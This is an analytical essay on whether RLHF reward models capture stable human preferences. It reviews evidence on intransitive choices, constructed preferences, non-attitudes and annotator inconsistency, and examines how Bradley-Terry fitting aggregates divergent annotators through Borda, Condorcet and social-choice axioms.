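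Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and gave each of them every pair 20 times. Because their answers varied, he looked at which option in each pair a person chose more often. If someone has fixed values with ordinary noise, and chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, they should also choose A over C at least half the time. Noise therefore can't create a circle in someone's true majority choices, but it can easily create one in a sample of 20, especially when the true probabilities are close to 50%.

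Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, report that only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity was significant under a proper statistical test, published in 1985. They counted more than 100 later studies that cited his result as established, and fewer than ten that mentioned the correction.

They also argue that a real majority circle would not show that a person's preferences were circular. In their example, a student's adviser chooses between meeting at the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop. She picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center equally often. The student doubts the adviser's rationality until she explains that she always picks the closer place. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and on any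 one day her ranking of the places is transitive.

This explanation limits the possible percentages. Whenever someone with a transitive ranking prefers C to A, they must also prefer B to A or C to B. So the share of occasions on which they prefer C to A can't exceed the share on which they prefer B to A plus the share on which they prefer C to B. If another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the explanation requires them to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain it.

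Six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside these limits, but only one by clearly more than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each made 818 choices across three sets of gambles and some distractors. Of the 54 sets of choices, one per student for each set of gambles, two violated the limits significantly, and both came from the same student. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would be expected to flag two or three of the 54 even if there were no real violations.

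Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. Their preferences would never be transitive, but they would choose each option over each other option 50% of the time, well within the test's limits. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects to the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice. He proposes instead that a person keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of questions but makes random errors in reporting them. Researchers can check this by looking at whole patterns of replies. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task. They find that a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time fits most individuals well,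 and that many of them violate Tversky's majority condition in the predicted way.

Researchers still dispute how many people have circular preferences, so this evidence against fixed utilities is weaker than the evidence from preference reversals. But the best-known defence of transitivity, by Regenwetter and colleagues, gives up stability, because it explains the data by letting each person's ranking vary from one occasion to the next. If a developer fitted scores to the adviser's choices, all three places would get the same score, and the model would predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. The scores would not capture her simple, consistent rule, because the model has no input for where she is teaching.

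Developers who look for circles in their own data should also be careful how they count them. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a person who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, their preferences contain one circle of three. If they prefer 0 to 101, their preferences contain 100 such circles, although only one pair is reversed in either case.

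### Preferences that people construct when asked

Slovic offered a more general account in 1995. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people form a preference when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant then, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. A treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" attracts more people than one described as having a "10% mortality rate" because the wording brings different considerations to mind.

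*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups had the same possible outcomes, going home with either the mug or the money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 among those who chose and $7.12 among those asked whether they would sell, presumably because giving up a mug feels worse than failing to gain one.

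Random error does not explain the difference between the two groups' median values for the mug. The experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so if each student had a fixed value for the mug and random error was the same in both groups, the medians should have been close.

Infante and colleagues also describe a study of office workers who chose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Researchers who recorded the choices but not the time of day could mistake this effect for noise, because they would see only that people sometimes wanted an apple and sometimes a Mars bar.

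Random error can describe constructed preferences quite well as long as the conditions stay the same. The political scientist John Zaller suggested that people hold many considerations on a topic and answer from a sample of those that happen to be salient. If the wording and screen layout are fixed, an annotator who answers this way produces replies much like those of a random utility model. But a new wording changes which considerations come to mind, and this changes the average reply. A developer's good estimate of what people choose under the old wording may then be a poor guide to what they choose under the new one.

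### Answers from people who have no opinion

People may sometimes answer a question without having or forming an opinion about it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, individuals' answers in different years were only weakly related. Answers four years apart agreed about as much as answers two years apart, though they should have agreed less if people's opinions had drifted. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and most of the others answered more or less at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results can change dramatically when "don't know" is an option.

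Random error can account for much of Converse's evidence, though it is a matter of dispute what the error means. In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that most people did have stable opinions, and that vague questions measured them badly. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question and 80% of them give the same answer in two interviews. Perhaps 60% have firm opinions and the other 40% toss a coin, as Converse might say. Or perhaps everyone has an opinion and reports it correctly 88.7% of the time, as Achen might say. Three interviews can't separate these explanations, because both predict that 70% of people will give the same answer every time. With four interviews the predictions finally differ:

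| Answers in four interviews | 40% toss a coin | Everyone has an opinion, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 65% | 62% |
| Three to one | 20% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 6% |

Datasets of comparisons rarely include even a second reply from the same annotator, so they can't settle the question for RLHF.

If non-attitudes are random, they shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. For example, if 80% of the annotators who have a preference choose answer A over B, the gap between the two scores is 1.39. If 40% of all annotators have no preference and choose at random, A's share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.75. A bigger problem arises if people with no preference all follow the same habit, such as picking the longer answer. Their replies would be perfectly repeatable, so they would look like genuine preferences on a retest.

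It is unclear how far Converse's findings apply to annotators. He asked people about government policy, often in abstract terms, whereas annotators compare two concrete texts. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the most trouble when annotators judge political neutrality, emotional support or harm.

### Inconsistent ratings in two alignment datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets of people's ratings. In PRISM, people rated language models' answers in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

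By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The two PRISM rates are hard to reconcile. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the researchers counted 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. This larger set probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which an annotator has good reason to rate differently. If the 56.4% median also comes from that set, it is weak evidence about stability.

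The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated exactly the same answer by the same model, to the same prompt, more than once. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted them by likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
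| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers chose the 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement. They classed a large change as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries in that class. These changes might instead reflect preferences that depend on the alternatives. PRISM's annotators often rated several models' replies side by side, so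 the same greeting might have received 100 next to dull replies and 50 next to a warmer one.

PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, so there the researchers tested wording. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be equivalent requests. On these three, 70.8% of the differences were within 15 points and 16.7% were above 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The average ratings help to separate random variation from an effect of wording:

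| Subject of the two prompts | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of the annotators changed their rating sharply on the app prompts, but the averages barely moved, which is what random error would produce. The change on the reactor prompts looks more like a real effect of wording, since the average fell by 15 points. Even there, an annotator might reasonably think that one request sounds like sabotage and the other like a reckless attempt to generate more power. Because nobody rated the same wording twice, we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed if the wording had stayed the same.

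The other four pairs differed in substance, and one researcher decided which prompt in each ought to seem more harmful. Annotators reversed this order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that seven pairs of prompts are too few to generalise from.

All these figures also come from ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator who is 20 points more generous on Friday than on Monday will look inconsistent by the 15-point rule, but may rank every pair of answers the same way on both days. Comparisons remove this drift, so they might show less inconsistency. But about a third of choices changed in the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which suggests that the inconsistency would not be negligible.

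Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how inconsistency affects collective verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as animal abuse or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of prompts rated by the same person. Most annotators varied less within themes than in random sets, so their ratings had some structure. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards permissiveness, which ordinary noise models do not predict.

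However, their measure rates an annotator who gives 95 to everything about animal abuse as very consistent. It rates one who gives 30 to the milder cat scene and 90 to the graphic one as less consistent, even though that difference is correct by the researchers' own wording test. The strict annotators may therefore look consistent partly because they distinguish less between prompts on the same theme.

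The researchers claim that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To simulate a small labelling project, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts. If the simulation covered all of them, 17 flips would be 11.3%, and only the two counts together (28 flips, or 18.7%) would come close to the published figure. The researchers did not test a randomly chosen half of the annotators, which would also flip some verdicts on prompts near the borderline.

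### Whether better noise models or more careful annotators would help

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that a richer statistical model could account for these inconsistencies, for instance by giving each annotator their own level of reliability or adding an effect for each item. They accept that such models are available, but say that a developer should treat different kinds of inconsistency differently, by discarding non-attitudes, rewording confusing questions, and keeping weak preferences. This is fair, but a richer model could in principle make the same distinctions if annotators had answered some questions twice and in different wordings. Without such data, no one can check either the model or a researcher's classification.

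Another reply is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who passed attention checks. Neither point rules out inattention. An attention check catches someone who ignores the instructions, but it may not catch someone who reads advice carefully and then rushes through pleasantries such as greetings, where we would most expect people to hurry.

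Their own framework also has trouble distinguishing a weak preference from none. In its formal version, someone with a genuine preference answers the same question the same way almost every time. An annotator who picks their favourite 80% of the time would fail this test, although Ghafouri and colleagues are willing to train on choices that hold in 75% of contexts.

They recommend that developers repeat 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between. In a project with a budget of $5,000, repeating 5% would cost $250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats for each annotator, which is enough to tell a very consistent person from one who answers at random, but too few to judge ordinary annotators. With 20 repeats, someone whose true rate of agreement is 68% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 85%.

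High agreement between an annotator's original and retest answers wouldn't show that the developer had measured the right thing. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently on a retest, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though they had answered different questions.

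### The consistent chooser behind the errors

Calling a changed answer an error assumes that there was a correct answer for that person. Infante and colleagues challenge this assumption in economics, where many economists now accept that choices depend on context but still want to base policy on what people really prefer. These economists usually treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Daniel Hausman, who criticizes the economists' view of preferences, calls this "preference purification" and supports a version of it.

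Infante and colleagues discuss the example of a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. The patient's answers contradict one another. Some economists propose fitting a psychological model to the answers, with separate terms for the patient's values and for known biases, then setting the bias terms to zero and using the remaining terms to choose the treatment. Developers do something similar when they estimate how much annotators favour long responses and subtract the effect.

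Infante and colleagues say that this treats a person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. Psychologists have explained many of the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

To test the idea, they imagine a customer called Joe in a cafeteria who takes whichever of cake or fruit is nearer the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but makes no mistakes, forgets nothing and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still may not be able to rank them, because there may be no fact or rule of logic that determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If he can't rank them, he may still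 feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. So even someone who makes no mistakes may choose differently depending on the layout of the counter.

If we insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily. We could not find out which ranking he would invent, and Infante and colleagues doubt that it would be Joe's preference in any meaningful sense.

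Joe might not even be inconsistent by his own standards. Drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach, Infante and colleagues suggest that he may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options. A stable utility function could then describe all his choices, as long as it covered positions as well as foods. It could also describe the mug choices if it gave one value to gaining a mug and another to losing one. But this doesn't work for an ordinary reward model, which scores the answer without information about the circumstances in which the annotator saw it.

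Hausman objected to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's account of his position. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't endorse everything behavioural economists do, but maintain that his reply still relies on an inner rational agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, tries to defend purification without one. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would make a person's attitudes coherent without supposing that a hidden part of the person already has those preferences. This avoids the dubious psychology, but there may be several ways to make the same attitudes coherent. A student could consistently value the mug at $3.12, at $7.12 or at something in between.

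The random utility model has the same structure as the picture that Infante and colleagues criticize, with fixed values as the inner agent and noise as the shell. Xing's attention model shares this structure because it refers to the values annotators would assign after taking in everything relevant. Developers can use either model to predict replies without believing in the inner agent, but if they claim to have recovered what annotators really want, they need a reason to think there is a single answer to recover.

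Infante and colleagues accept that people's choices are sometimes mistaken. When energy companies sell the same gas at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking what the customer thinks. Similarly, an annotator asked to pick the accurate answer makes a mistake by choosing one that names the wrong president, and a developer can correct it. In other comparisons, preferences depend on the question. If annotators prefer a gentle reply to a grieving user when asked which is kinder, and a brisk one when asked which is more useful, there may be no further fact about which reply they really prefer.

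## What pooling many people's comparisons yields

A reward model usually learns from many annotators at once, without any input for who made which choice. Even if every annotator has a perfectly stable utility function, the score fitted to their combined choices may not match any of them. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and each always chooses the one they prefer:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice |
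|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| 40 people | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.94 | |

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fit puts A ahead by log(60/40) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. Nobody in the group has that gap. Sixty people prefer A by 0.1 and forty prefer B by 0.9, so on average B is better by 0.3.

The fit favours A because each choice counts the same however much the person cares. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general effect, in which weak preferences get too much influence and strong ones too little. Noise in people's choices can reduce this effect. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their utilities multiplied by 10, the sixty choose A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while the forty almost always choose B. B then wins 56% of the comparisons. If the multiplier is 50, everyone is nearly consistent again and A wins almost 60%.

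Calling B the better answer on average assumes that one person's utilities can be compared with another's. But von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no fixed unit, so we can divide the forty people's utilities by ten. The averages then become 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B, putting A ahead. Critics who say that the fit gets the average wrong therefore need some way to compare strength of preference between people, and choices alone don't provide one.

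### Majorities that go in circles

The hot-coffee and iced-coffee drinkers' combined choices broke the cycle condition, but at least they had a majority ranking. Three people with consistent preferences may not have one. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use a classic example named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
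|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The fitted model gives all three answers the same score, as with the adviser's three meeting places, although each person has a definite favourite.

Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that even with three annotators, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. This should worry developers less if people's rankings are similar, and the cyclic part of Chatbot Arena's votes was small.

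### The fit as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from comparisons when its input leaves out something that affects people's choices. They call the missing information "hidden context", such as who the annotator is, what day it is, or which instructions the annotator followed.

They prove that the fit ranks options by their Borda count, an option's average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes that developers draw pairs uniformly at random and that every option can have its own score. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the equivalent voting rule, in which a candidate gets one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

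The reason is that the fitted scores predict the right number of wins for each option, as they did for the three poems. For every option a, adding up over all the options b:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b)

The left side rises with r(a), so the option with more wins must have the higher score.

This makes the order of A and B depend on what else people compare them with. Suppose the sixty people who prefer A rank a third answer, C, last, and the forty who prefer B rank C second. A then beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B always beats C. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 140 times, A 120 times and C 40 times. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B now scores higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about either and most people still rank A first.

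A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to select the Condorcet winner. Here that failure happens to favour the answer with the higher average utility. If the third answer were instead one that the sixty ranked second and the forty ranked last, A would win 160 times and B only 80.

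Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's own utilities. An option therefore gets the same percentile from someone who desperately needs it as from someone who finds it only marginally the best. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives a minority of information they need to afford college. They add that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

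Borda's rule also rewards insincere voting. When the sixty truthfully rank A first, B second and C last, B wins. If they pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, so A wins. An annotator who understands the rule and cares about the outcome may therefore have a reason to misreport a preference, and the false label would affect the reward model like any other label.

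Hidden context can come from the instructions as well as from the people. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half the labels say which answer is more helpful and half say which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each half and another on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful:

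| Labels used | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both follows neither standard. The researchers then trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the share of cases in which the harmful answer scored higher to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. A wide range suggests that annotators were applying different standards, which a single score can't show.

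### Who wins depends on which answers people see

Developers rarely draw pairs uniformly, because a language model writes the answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to this case. If the answers in each pair come independently from some distribution, the fit ranks an answer by its average chance of beating an answer drawn from that distribution. The scores implicit in DPO rank answers the same way.

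In one example, two equally large groups choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. The first group's utilities for three answers are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. When one set of scores is fitted to both groups' comparisons, the second answer scores above the first if the third makes up 2% of the answers sampled, but below it if the third makes up 4%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the scores the fit converges to depend on how often each answer is sampled.

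To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different groups of Americans from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions (20%), some change in how often each option was sampled would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the top option. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. These figures depend on the estimated utilities, which came from a formula related to Bradley-Terry, and results for survey options may not carry over to chatbot answers.

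Other sampling schemes can move the fit further from a plain Borda count. In a simulated robot task in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program judged which of two predicted outcomes was closer to what happened. With non-uniform sampling, the order of the best-fitting scores differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions. Some distortions can be corrected. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), for example, mentions a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that near-copies of an answer don't distort the result.

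### Standards that the fit fails

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
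- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does.

In the three-answer example, the fit already violates the second, because it returns B, A, C when the majority ranking is A, B, C. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both, even if every pair gets the same number of comparisons. The result also holds for a broad class of other loss functions.

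It is surprising that a fit can overrule a unanimous preference, but a small example shows how it happens. Suppose the reward can use only length and accuracy. Everyone's utility rises by 0.1 for each unit of accuracy. Sixty people also gain 1 for each unit of length, while forty lose 1. They compare three pairs, each answering a different prompt:

| How the first answer differs from the second | Share choosing the first |
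|---|---|
| 10 units longer | 60% |
| 1 unit longer, 5 units less accurate | 60% |
| Half a unit more accurate | 100% |

The best-fitting weights are 0.043 for length and −0.031 for accuracy, so the answer everyone prefers in the third pair gets the lower score. The weight on length is small because only 60% of people choose the longer answer in the first pair, even though it is 10 units longer. That weight is too small to explain why 60% also choose the longer, less accurate answer in the second pair, so the fit compensates with a negative weight on accuracy, which raises the scores of less accurate answers.

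It is less clear how far this applies to real reward models, because their last layer computes a weighted sum of features, but developers also train the layers that produce those features. Ge and colleagues note that Pareto optimality holds if each answer can have its own score. They also design a rule that uses weighted sums and meets both axioms. It builds on Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals each option beats by a majority.

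Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well in practice, despite failing such basic tests, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They prove that if every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, Bradley-Terry fitting does satisfy pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Each choice share is then either 0% or 100%, so an answer's Borda count is the number of other answers it beats.

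When each pair gets only one label, the theorem still holds, but the "majority" on each pair is one person. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, drawn from the sixty who rank A, B, C and the forty who rank B, C, A, then B beats both rivals in 40% of such datasets, A does so in 36%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle. The fit satisfies the theorem every time, yet it puts A, the whole population's Condorcet winner, alone at the top only 36% of the time. If one annotator ranks all the answers, as in Ouyang and colleagues' project, the theorem implies only that the fit can reproduce that annotator's ranking.

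Two of the theorem's other assumptions are doubtful. One is that the data include every pair of answers, when they are often too sparse for that. The other is that every answer can have its own score, whereas a reward model generalises across similar answers to different prompts. Because of this generalisation, a 60–40 split among annotators can reappear across similar pairs even though no single pair has two labels.

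Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's success on these standards "largely incidental", a by-product of labelling costs, and show that RLHF still fails Pareto optimality when one annotator's choices go in a circle. They recommend collecting several labels per pair and training on the majority's choice, which makes the fit follow Copeland's method and satisfy both of Ge and colleagues' axioms. For the sixty and the forty, this returns A to first place, although A has the lower average utility if the utilities in the first table are comparable. Developers can't tell from the comparisons whether majorities or averages matter more, so they have to decide that themselves.

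### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a ratio called distortion. It divides the highest average utility that any language model could achieve by the average utility of the trained one, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that training might yield half the utility it could have. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities:

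P(A over B) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B)))

A larger β means more consistent choices. When each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number:

| β | How often a person chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
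|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable because answers with very different average utilities can get the same share of votes. Let β be 10, and suppose about 5 people in 100 value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 95 value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The 5 or so who value A nearly always choose it, and the rest choose against it slightly more often than not, so every pair splits 50–50. No method can then pick out A except by luck, although its average utility is five times that of any other answer.

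Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when training must stay close to the starting model. Under that constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the example that shows this, most comparisons involve an answer C that the model almost never writes. RLHF's scores for answers A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C, so A can score higher than B even when B has far more utility.

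These bounds are for populations constructed to be as difficult as possible, so they don't estimate what RLHF loses in practice. A method with a better worst case may also do no better for a particular population. In the example of the sixty and the forty, a model trained with Nash learning would write A every time, just as one trained with ordinary RLHF would.

Shirali and colleagues tested a milder case. They relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset as if its annotators belonged to three groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. An ordinary reward model matched the average of the three groups' utilities on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three groups agreed on raised this to 93.9%. So pooling reduced accuracy here, but the pooled score still predicted the average well.

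### Groups that comparisons can't reveal

If each person makes only one comparison, it is impossible in general to find the groups in the data and fit a score to each, even with infinitely many people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their proof, half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, so choices between any two options split 50–50, as they would if nobody had any preferences.

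Asking people to choose among three options can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the population assigns utilities of 3, 0 and −3 to hot, lukewarm and iced coffee, and the other half assigns −3, 0 and 3. If everyone chooses with Bradley-Terry noise, each pair splits evenly. But when people choose among all three by Luce's rule, hot and iced coffee each get about 48% and lukewarm gets 5%. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues show that three-way choices identify the mix of preferences if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and the options vary enough. Rankings like those Ouyang and colleagues collected give at least this much information, but breaking them into pairs loses it.

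Without such data, nobody can reliably recover average utility either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that learns from anonymous comparisons ranks average utilities wrongly for some populations. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to people whose choices are noisy. They also use pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person to estimate how much people's preferences differ and correct part of the error.

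### What it takes for the score to be a shared utility

The formula can be fitted to pooled choices even if people disagree, but interpreting the score as a utility function they share requires them to agree. Micha (2025), in a summary also titled *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, writes that a random utility model implies a "common, unobservable ground truth", of which each comparison is a noisy estimate. This is reasonable when annotators judge which answer names the right president, but much less so when they disagree because their values differ.

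Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fit ranks answers by average utility despite the disagreement. Suppose each person's utility for an answer is the population's average plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent across answers and all follow the same distribution. That distribution needn't be Gumbel; any ordinary one, such as the normal, will do. The sixty and the forty violate this condition because they disagree far more about A, whose utility ranges from 0.1 to 1, than about B, whose utility ranges from 0.9 to 1. An answer that takes sides on a moral question is likely to divide annotators more than one that declines to, so the condition will often fail where people's values differ.

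Asking people the same question more than once can show how much of their disagreement is lasting. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from wavering, or from ties that the format hides. If 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B, two people chosen at random give different answers 48% of the time, while one person asked twice never does. If instead everyone chooses A with a probability of 60%, both rates are 48%. The difference between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, and an option to abstain reveals the ties. The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their lasting preference, so if people repeat their first answer because they remember it, the disagreement will look more lasting than it is.

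A small gap would support treating annotators as noisy copies of one another. A large gap wouldn't by itself make the ranking wrong, because lasting differences can also satisfy the condition if they are spread the same way across all the answers. It would show that the score combines different people's preferences. The formula and the sampling determine how it combines them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule. Defenders can still call the score a summary of replies, as an election result is a summary of votes. Anyone who reports the winner also has to say which rule produced it, because Borda's rule and Copeland's can pick different winners from the same replies.

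## Why optimising the score assumes more than fitting it

Developers fit scores to choose among answers or to train a language model. A defender can argue that even for these uses, the scores only need to put the answers in the right order. Sun and colleagues call this requirement order consistency. A learned reward meets it if, for any two answers, the one with the higher true reward also gets the higher score. Stretching the top of the scale would change the predicted choice probabilities but, they write, "won't affect optimization results".

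### When only the ranking matters

If only the order matters, developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues instead label the preferred answer in each comparison a winner and the rejected one a loser, then train an ordinary classifier to predict, from the prompt and one answer, whether that answer won. The classifier's log odds serve as the score. Its input doesn't include the opposing answer. If it could give every answer its own score, and developers drew pairs uniformly at random, it would rank answers by the share of comparisons they won. This is the Borda order, which the Bradley-Terry fit also produces.

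Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets and a reward model in place of human annotators. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. If one answer in each pair were correct and annotators erred independently at the same rate, the 73% agreement in OpenAI's project would mean about 16% of labels were wrong.

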